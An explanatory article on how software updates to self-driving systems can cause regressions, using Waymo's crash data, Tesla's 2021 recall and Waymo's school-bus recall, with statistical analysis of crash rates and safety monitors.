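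In image recognition research, a negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. In the example of 10,000 scenarios, 0.5% changed from fail to pass and 0.3% changed from pass to fail, so the negative flip rate is 0.3% and the pass rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

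Retraining causes negative flips because it lowers the average error over all the training examples without protecting any particular correct answer. A network that classifies images in effect draws boundaries between categories, and new examples move those boundaries. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a case close to a boundary can fall on the wrong side after a slight shift. Cases the old network classified confidently can flip too, for example if a misleading pattern in the data influenced the answer. A network might have learned to recognise roadworks partly from orange cones, and new images of cones in shop car parks could weaken that association.

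A model retrained on the old and new data together can still get examples wrong that the previous version got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of these errors, called negative flips, when models are updated this way. That result is for classification, not driving. Driving systems have an additional difficulty, because the output of one network is often the input of another. If a retrained detector reports a cyclist half a second earlier but with a less accurate speed, the planner receives input it has not met before and may drive differently, even though nobody has changed the planner.

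### A better driving network with a less effective monitor

Retraining a driving network can also make its safety monitor less effective, as Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation. They tested five saved versions of their network on the same 2,400 trips. The trips began at 150 places in a town, with four levels of traffic at each place and four random variations of each level.

The monitor's measured coverage is the share of the network's crashes that it prevented. The crash rate of the whole car is then the network's own crash rate multiplied by (1 − coverage). The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had the most training.

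| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor (second → fifth version) | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version crashed less than the second when it drove alone, but more when it drove with the monitor. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose by 13%. An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and assumed that it still applied to the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

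Each trip could include only one crash, so there were at most 600 crashes per version at each level of traffic. The 4% increase in normal traffic could therefore be chance, but the fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is far too large to be chance. The experiment probably overstates how well the monitor would work on the road, because Terrosi and colleagues let it prevent crashes but did not simulate crashes that its false alarms might cause.

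Suppose retraining halves a network's failure rate from 10⁻³ per trip to 5×10⁻⁴. If the monitor caught 90% of the old network's failures, it must catch more than 80% of the new one's for the car to become safer. If it catches only 75%, the car's crash rate rises from 10⁻⁴ to 1.25×10⁻⁴ per trip. Testing the network and the monitor separately does not show whether the monitor still catches enough of the network's failures. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the two together after every change to the learned part.

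### Which evidence an update makes out of date

A safety case might cite the monitor's coverage as one item of evidence. After an update, the company has to find every item that no longer describes the current system. It also has to check whether the safety case's claims still make sense, since a claim may refer to a component that no longer exists or a speed limit that the company has since raised.

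*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) suggests a way to automate part of this search. Each item of evidence would carry a list of everything used to produce it, with version numbers. A program would compare these with the current versions and flag the evidence if any differed. The table applies the idea to an invented update that retrains a pedestrian detector, changing it from version 7 to version 8.

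| Evidence | Inputs on its list | Still valid after the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength tests of the brakes | Brakes 2 | Yes |
| Error rate of the pedestrian detector | Detector 7, test images 4 | No |
| Results of the collision scenarios | Detector 7, planner 5, simulator 9 | No |
| Coverage of the safety monitor | Monitor 3, detector 7, planner 5 | No, although the monitor has not changed |

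The program could also follow chains of evidence. If a component's test results go into an analysis of possible failures, and that analysis goes into a calculation of the car's overall risk, the program would flag all three when new test results came in. But it can find only the connections engineers have listed. If someone left the detector off the monitor's list, the old coverage figure would appear current. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested such a program.

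When a flag shows that evidence is old, engineers still have to replace it. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), two of whom work at Volvo Cars, interviewed eight specialists about how car manufacturers do this. Before each change, engineers analyse its effects and decide which safety activities they must repeat. Analysing hazards takes weeks to months, and even a small change to the speed range can require a new or revised analysis. Companies therefore tend to collect several changes and analyse them together. This saves work, but it delays improvements and makes it harder to find out which change was responsible if the new release is worse.

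According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo argues in its safety case that consistent use of its methods and decision process will produce acceptably safe releases, both at first and after later updates. The tests of a particular release belong to the readiness review, so an ordinary update requires new test results but leaves most of the general argument in place. The drawback is that the safety of each release depends on how reliable the process is. If the process approves a bad release, Waymo has to find out what went wrong with the process as well as repair the software.

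Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, including one for systems that change. That template covers whether the chosen changes are adequate, whether engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and whether the tools and procedures for making changes are good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to write down and answer "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. For a retrained network, one defeater might be that the test scenarios included too few of the situations in which retraining changed the car's behaviour.

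### Simulators and missing scenarios

All of Waymo's collision-avoidance results come from simulation, so the company checks the simulator against track tests. Before starting driverless service in a new area, it stages about 70 scenarios with soft mannequins and lets the candidate release drive, even if it hits a mannequin. The simulator passes if it predicts at least as many collisions as happen on the track and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most of the scenarios. Kusano and colleagues therefore regard the simulator's collision counts as conservative.

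That is reassuring for a comparison with a fixed standard, but less so for a comparison between releases. If the simulator overestimates collisions more for the old release than for the new one, the new release will look better than it is. The track check is also limited to targets a car can hit without hurting anyone. Engineers can't use it to check high-speed crashes between vehicles, which are among the most important events to simulate correctly.

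Song and colleagues' interviewees described similar gaps. Simulators often get reflections, materials and sensor behaviour wrong, so one good enough to test a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. One interviewee added that a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's computer. Tests of the original network therefore may not show how the installed version will behave.

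Even an accurate simulator can't reveal a failure in a scenario that nobody has thought to include. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by its test drivers, all in situations where another road user had caused the conflict. Its scenario set did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. Finding such gaps is a good reason to keep test drivers on the road. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but a test result from before the additions would have provided little evidence about those situations, even if it was statistically significant. Song and colleagues found that companies also keep expanding their scenario collections, without an established way to tell when they have enough.

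### Tesla's withdrawn release

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners in its limited early-access programme for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Claims Journal (2021) calls it version 10.3 of the FSD beta, and the recall filing uses the firmware number 2021.36.5.2. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Tesla gave its account in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

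The update had broken communication between two computer chips in the car. The fault appeared when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which it monitors its surroundings while parked, or from a standby mode for moving without a driver inside. The neural networks on the chip that had been asleep could then run irregularly. They sometimes calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which could make the emergency braking system react to a danger that did not exist.

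Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the car to earlier software, or did both. Tesla judged unexpected braking to be the greater danger, so some drivers temporarily lost a system that can prevent crashes. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall 11,728 cars. It received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

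In this regression, the networks produced wrong results because the software around them had changed, not because of retraining, so testing the networks alone would not have revealed the problem. A traffic simulation could also have missed it if every test began with the car already awake. Waymo's collision-avoidance simulator, for example, assigns each part of the software a fixed processing time based on measurements from real cars, so it would probably not reproduce a chip that ran irregularly after waking. Waymo tests its hardware separately. To find Tesla's fault before release, someone would have had to park a car, let it go to sleep, wake it and then drive near other vehicles.

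The early-access programme kept the fault away from most Tesla owners, but a much smaller first stage might not have revealed it. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had first sent the update to 100 cars and owners had reported problems at the same rate, the chance of receiving at least one report would have been about 28%. With 1,000 cars, it would have been about 96%.

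## Waymo's crash record across many releases

Tesla's owners noticed the 2021 fault within hours because their cars braked for no reason, but no single passenger would notice a software release that caused one more cyclist injury every ten million miles. Such a regression would appear, if at all, in the fleet's crash record, and Waymo publishes the largest such record for driverless cars.

### The figures to June 2026

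Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes in those miles, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
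| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences on the page. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. Waymo describes the difference in the last row, 841, as the number of injury crashes prevented. Any error in the benchmark also makes that number wrong.

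The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) comes from the first row. A crash counts as serious if a police report records that anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, died or had an incapacitating injury. Waymo requests the police report only if it reported an alleged serious or fatal injury to NHTSA, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. The figure for human drivers includes every crash with those police codes. Waymo's total could therefore miss a crash that the company reported as moderate and the police recorded as incapacitating. Three missed crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

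### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo's sensors record its collisions in detail. Working out a suitable human baseline is harder, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, because people don't report every crash and crash rates vary by area.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2024) built the baseline in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data*. They combined state police records with estimates of miles driven, and kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, which excluded freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi that collides with another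 car is one crashed vehicle, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles.

Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. If it drives a share wᵢ of its miles in small area i, where human drivers have a crash rate of hᵢ, the benchmark is:

B = Σ wᵢhᵢ

If a fleet drives 70% of its miles downtown, where human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles, and 30% in suburbs, where they have 2, its benchmark is 4.8 crashes per million miles. This adjustment does not account for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

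NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, for which it has no estimate of under-reporting. Those two comparisons therefore probably understate Waymo's reductions slightly.

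Two peer-reviewed studies led by Waymo researchers established the method. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.14 million miles to October 2023. The abstract on Waymo's site reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% lower than the 2.80 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the reduction as 80%. With so few miles, one more injury crash would account for the difference between the two percentages.

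The same team's second study, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's summary reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. On the current data page, they account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes and are 48% below the benchmark.

### An independent check

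The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each robotaxi crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. That left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

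The judgement was subjective, but Teoh and colleagues included the doubtful cases, which makes Waymo's record look worse. They also used a much simpler human benchmark, which covered the whole urban area around each city. The table compares their injury rates for human drivers with Waymo's.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Human benchmark (Waymo) | Human rate (Teoh and colleagues) |
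|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In San Francisco, the two human rates differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but even against the lower human rates, which leave out unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate is 47% to 63% lower.

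### Criticisms and replies

Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not alone make a fleet "safe", since the human figure includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) did compare Waymo with newer cars in *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, using liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

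Another objection is that empty robotaxis lower the injury count, because a car on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Only 19% of the crashes with empty cars involved a possible injury, compared with 45% of the others. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. By a rough calculation, the sample would have had about 38% more injury crashes if the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others. Raising Waymo's current count by that much would still leave it about 75% below the benchmark.

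Companies must report every injury or airbag deployment to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the case numbers so that others can check its totals. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete, but this is hard to sustain for crashes. A crash rate does, however, leave out dangerous driving that hits nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, that crash is not in Waymo's injury count.

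Companies don't have to report mileage nationally, as they do crashes, but Waymo does so voluntarily. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current system for gathering crash data is too weak to monitor much larger fleets continuously.

### How a bad release can hide in the total

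All these figures pool many releases. Suppose Waymo's latest release had driven 4 million miles a week for six weeks, with three times the usual rate of injury crashes. Its 24 million miles would be 9% of the total, and the headline reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

Waymo gives several reasons for pooling. Recent miles already make up most of the total, smaller groups have less statistical power, and researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to pool when measuring whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes. Whether the newest release is safe is a separate question, which Waymo says it answers through its release approval process before the software reaches passengers.

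The crash count is also insensitive to changes in the software because other people cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64. If a new release doubled the crashes that the software causes, total crashes would rise by only about 16%. At roughly 30 injury crashes a quarter, that would be about five more, which is well within ordinary variation.

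### Subtracting one total from the next

Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, reported that Waymo's record is improving, with caveats. Successive versions of Waymo's data page can be used to test this, because subtracting each version's totals from the next version's gives the crashes and miles added between them. The earliest version used here covers data through September 2025 and was announced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

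| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.90) | 3.97 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.93) | 3.70 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.95) | 3.95 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 (0.35 to 0.77) | 3.17 |

The third row includes five injury crashes and 5.4 million miles from Atlanta, counted from the start of service there, because Waymo added the city to the comparison in that version. Without Atlanta, the rate is 0.65.

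The rate for April to June 2026 is 25% below the 0.71 for all earlier miles. But the ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 1.14, and if the true rate had never changed, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. A test for a steady trend across all four periods gives a similar result, with a p-value of about 0.16. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes also fell, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so that drop could also be chance. The crash counts make improvement plausible but do not establish it.

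Comparisons with older figures are even less reliable. The increase from 0.41 at 7 million miles to 0.67 today doesn't necessarily mean that the system has deteriorated. The early figure is based on about three crashes, and according to Waymo's release notes, the company only began counting injuries of unknown severity in October 2024.

The reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 90% to 92%, 94% and then 95% over the four versions, but Waymo's count was three in all of them. The percentage rose because the fleet drove another 144 million miles with no more serious crashes counted. Human drivers would have had about 28 over that distance, so this record is strong evidence that the recent software is safer than they are. It is weaker evidence that the software improved. With a constant crash rate, the chance that all three crashes would fall in the first 47% of the miles is about 10%,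 and some recent crashes may not be counted yet because they are waiting for a police report.

### When the roads change as well as the software

The crash rate can also fall because the cars drive on easier roads. In these two invented examples, each release drives 100 million miles, and the figures in brackets are crashes per million miles.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth into a dense city** | | |
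| Suburbs | 32 crashes in 80 million miles (0.40) | 14 in 40 million (0.35) |
| Dense centres | 20 in 20 million (1.00) | 54 in 60 million (0.90) |
| Total | 52 (0.52) | 68 (0.68) |
| **Growth onto freeways** | | |
| City streets | 63 in 90 million (0.70) | 48 in 60 million (0.80) |
| Freeways | 2 in 10 million (0.20) | 10 in 40 million (0.25) |
| Total | 65 (0.65) | 58 (0.58) |

Both examples show Simpson's paradox. In the first, the new release is safer on both kinds of road, but the overall rate rises by 31% because more of the driving is in dense centres. In the second, the new release is more dangerous on both kinds of road, but the overall rate falls by 11%.

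In Waymo's own data, adjusting for where the cars drove can greatly change the result. More of its driving from April to June was in Los Angeles, where its injury rate is highest. If each city had kept its earlier rate, the fleet would have had about 38 injury crashes that quarter. It had 27, so its injury rate looks 29% lower than before after adjusting for city.

Adjusting for location within cities removes most of that improvement. The human benchmark for the quarter's miles was 3.17 per million, compared with 3.91 for all earlier miles, which suggests the cars had moved to easier streets. Relative to the benchmark, Waymo's rate fell by only 7%, with an interval from 41% lower to 40% higher. The quarter would pass a non-inferiority test against the earlier record with a margin of 1.5 but not 1.25.

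This second adjustment also has a problem, because subtraction counts every correction to the published figures as something that happened on the road. In Phoenix, the expected number of serious human crashes is 9.5 in both the March and June versions, although Waymo drove another 11.6 million miles there in between. Either Waymo recalculated the benchmark for the older miles, or one of the figures is out of date. Totals can also change after publication. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reported 45 fewer serious crashes and 306 fewer airbag crashes, but a later copy of the same version has 47 and 305.

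Researchers could fix some of this with existing data. Waymo's downloads give its cumulative miles in each small area, and its release notes link to older copies. Researchers could subtract the older totals from the newer ones, area by area, and apply one fixed benchmark throughout. Freeway driving is harder to separate, because the benchmark excludes freeways and the page gives mileage by city, not by road type. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison.

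The main gap is mileage for each software version. Crash reports to NHTSA include the version, but Waymo does not publish miles by version, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for each one. Even the reported version may cover many updates. For example, a record on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. The same approach could reveal that one version has an unusually large share of, say, single-vehicle crashes, but it would miss a version that increased every type of crash by the same proportion.

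### Whether fatal crashes can yet be judged

Waymo includes fatal crashes in "serious injury or worse" and does not publish them separately. It says this is because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues' data suggest it may now have driven enough. In the areas and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles off freeways, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that drove 136 million miles without a fatal crash would show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That distance is about half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because they used deaths per mile on all American roads, whereas this rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash on urban streets.

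Waymo has had at most three fatal crashes, the number in the serious category, unless some of the unknown cases were also fatal. At the human rate, the chance of no fatal crashes in that distance is 0.3%, the chance of at most one is 1.8%, and the chance of at most three is 15%. The result therefore depends on how many of the serious crashes were fatal, which Waymo has not reported separately. It also depends on whether six fatal crashes is the right number to expect. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on streets with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and people probably have fewer fatal crashes per mile on such streets.

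Even a favourable result would apply only to the releases' pooled record, not to each release. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have one about every 91 million miles, or every five months at 4 million miles a week. A release that Waymo replaced after six weeks would probably have no fatal crashes, even if it were twice as deadly as the one before.

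## Waymo's school-bus update and the incidents after it

Waymo's crash record leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In 2025 and 2026, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo traced the problem to a software release, updated every affected car and filed a recall, but the incidents continued.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side. In Texas, drivers must stop when the lights are flashing and the arm is out, and wait until the bus moves off.

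### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation on October 17, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. NHTSA knew of only this incident but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles each week.

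The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who passed them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage. By October 29, it had found 12 illegal passes by Waymos since the school year began in August. Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), by which time the count had reached 19, including five since Waymo's letter. In one of the five, the car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when school buses were busiest, and Waymo declined.

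Four days later, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on December 5. Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, numbered 25E084 and filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the remedy in November, so the recall involved no new software.

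### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way while the school bus's red lights were still flashing.

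The software already had a feature that avoids blocking other vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a priority vehicle when it met a school bus. The regression came from the interaction between the new predictions and the existing feature, so testing the predictions alone might not have revealed it.

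In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to the reasoning behind the feature. He points out that a bus will not leave until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a car has no reason to get out of its way. If he is right, the design was wrong before August, and the new predictions only exposed the mistake.

The update was meant to make the car prioritize staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out over clearing the way for another vehicle. It also included other school-bus improvements, which Waymo did not describe. Waymo released the update as a hotfix before the next regular release and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17.

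Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, dated from September 25 to November 14, so at least seven of Austin's 19 incidents are not among them. Some of those may have happened before the faulty release spread in mid-September, because the district's count starts on August 19. In the videos, some cars stopped and then drove on, as Waymo described, but others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms before halting abruptly beside it. The Atlanta schools' count of nine incidents, reported by Education Week (2026), goes back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release. An update that fully fixed the recalled defect might still have left other causes in place.

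### Incidents after the update

On December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, another of its cars passed an Austin school bus. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the school district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This is unsurprising because a car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a mistake. A car park also lacks the traffic that might cause the car to classify itself as blocking someone.

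The district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January and 25 by February 10. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another on March 25.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. On January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

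This incident counts against Waymo's service, because remote assistance is part of how the cars operate. But it is weak evidence that the November update failed, since the car had stopped correctly and moved only after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

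### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall was adequate, for example whether its remedy works. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), this query will assess the November update and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed.

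NHTSA's opening document cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" occurred after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". At the end of November, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet twice on the same day, but those recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

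### Dividing by encounters

Most of the incidents could come after the update even if it made the fleet safer, because the count also depends on how much the fleet drove. The right measure of exposure here is encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 10 buses in a month when it meets 10,000 stopped buses, and 12 in a later month when it meets 20,000. Incidents have risen by 20%, but the rate per encounter has fallen by 40%.

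Several things that affect the incident count changed around the time of the update. Waymo's fleet grew to 4,488 driverless cars by late November 2026, and its Austin service area expanded to 140 square miles. School holidays took buses off the roads for weeks at a time. The Atlanta video and NHTSA's investigation made schools, journalists and Waymo look harder for incidents. Austin's bus cameras affected the comparison less, because the district had installed them on all its buses by 2024 and they recorded passes both before and after the update. In places without such cameras, the count depends more on whether somebody films the car and reports it.

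A fix also tends to follow an unusually bad period. If incidents rise partly by chance, they will probably fall afterwards even if the fix does nothing. Waymo's engineers found the defect while investigating a rise in illegal passes, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the update's effect.

Dividing violations by the wrong measure of exposure can be as misleading as ignoring exposure. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion article in School Transportation News, compared 25 violations by about 100 Waymos in Austin with about 8,000 by all drivers, using the 2.1 million vehicles in the wider area. It concluded that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, while many of those 2.1 million vehicles rarely meet one of the district's buses. A fair comparison requires the number of school-bus encounters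 for each group, which is also missing from Waymo's own claim to be better than human drivers around school buses.

### Five incidents during the rollout

The district's five incidents after November 5 all happened while Waymo was still updating its cars. The last of the 19 incidents was on November 14, and Waymo finished installing the update on November 17. The five incidents are therefore not direct evidence that the completed update failed. November 5 is the right date for dividing the district's count, but the completed fix should be judged by what happened after November 17.

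To test whether the rate changed after November 5, we can take the total of 19 incidents as given and ask how they should divide between the two periods. If the rate per encounter stayed the same, each incident had a probability q of falling in the later period, where q is that period's share of all encounters. The probability that exactly k of N incidents fall there is:

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

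This is a conditional binomial test. It does not need an estimate of the underlying rate, only the two periods' shares of exposure.

Waymo has not published how often its vehicles encounter stopped school buses in Austin, so school days serve as a proxy here. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 videos run from August 19 to November 14. About 11% of the school days in that period came after November 5. If the district had checked all its footage up to its letter of November 20, the share would be about 16%. Growth in the fleet would raise either figure, so 15% is a reasonable guess for the share of encounters after November 5.

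| Share of encounters after November 5 | Incidents expected after that date, out of 19 | Chance of five or more if the rate did not change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 15% | 2.9 | 14% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 33% |

If 15% of the exposure came after November 5, the observed rate roughly doubled after that date, but the 95% interval runs from 43% lower to about six times as high. The figures show no improvement, but they cannot prove that the cars got worse. The 15% is a guess, and the result depends on it. The increase would look statistically significant at 10%, but could easily be due to chance at 20%.

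Even a perfect update would have been hard to detect in those few days. If Waymo installed it at a steady pace from November 5 to 17, only about 38% of the driving up to November 14 would have been on the new software. A perfect update would then have reduced the number of incidents from about 2.5, at the earlier rate, to about 1.5.

### What happened after the rollout

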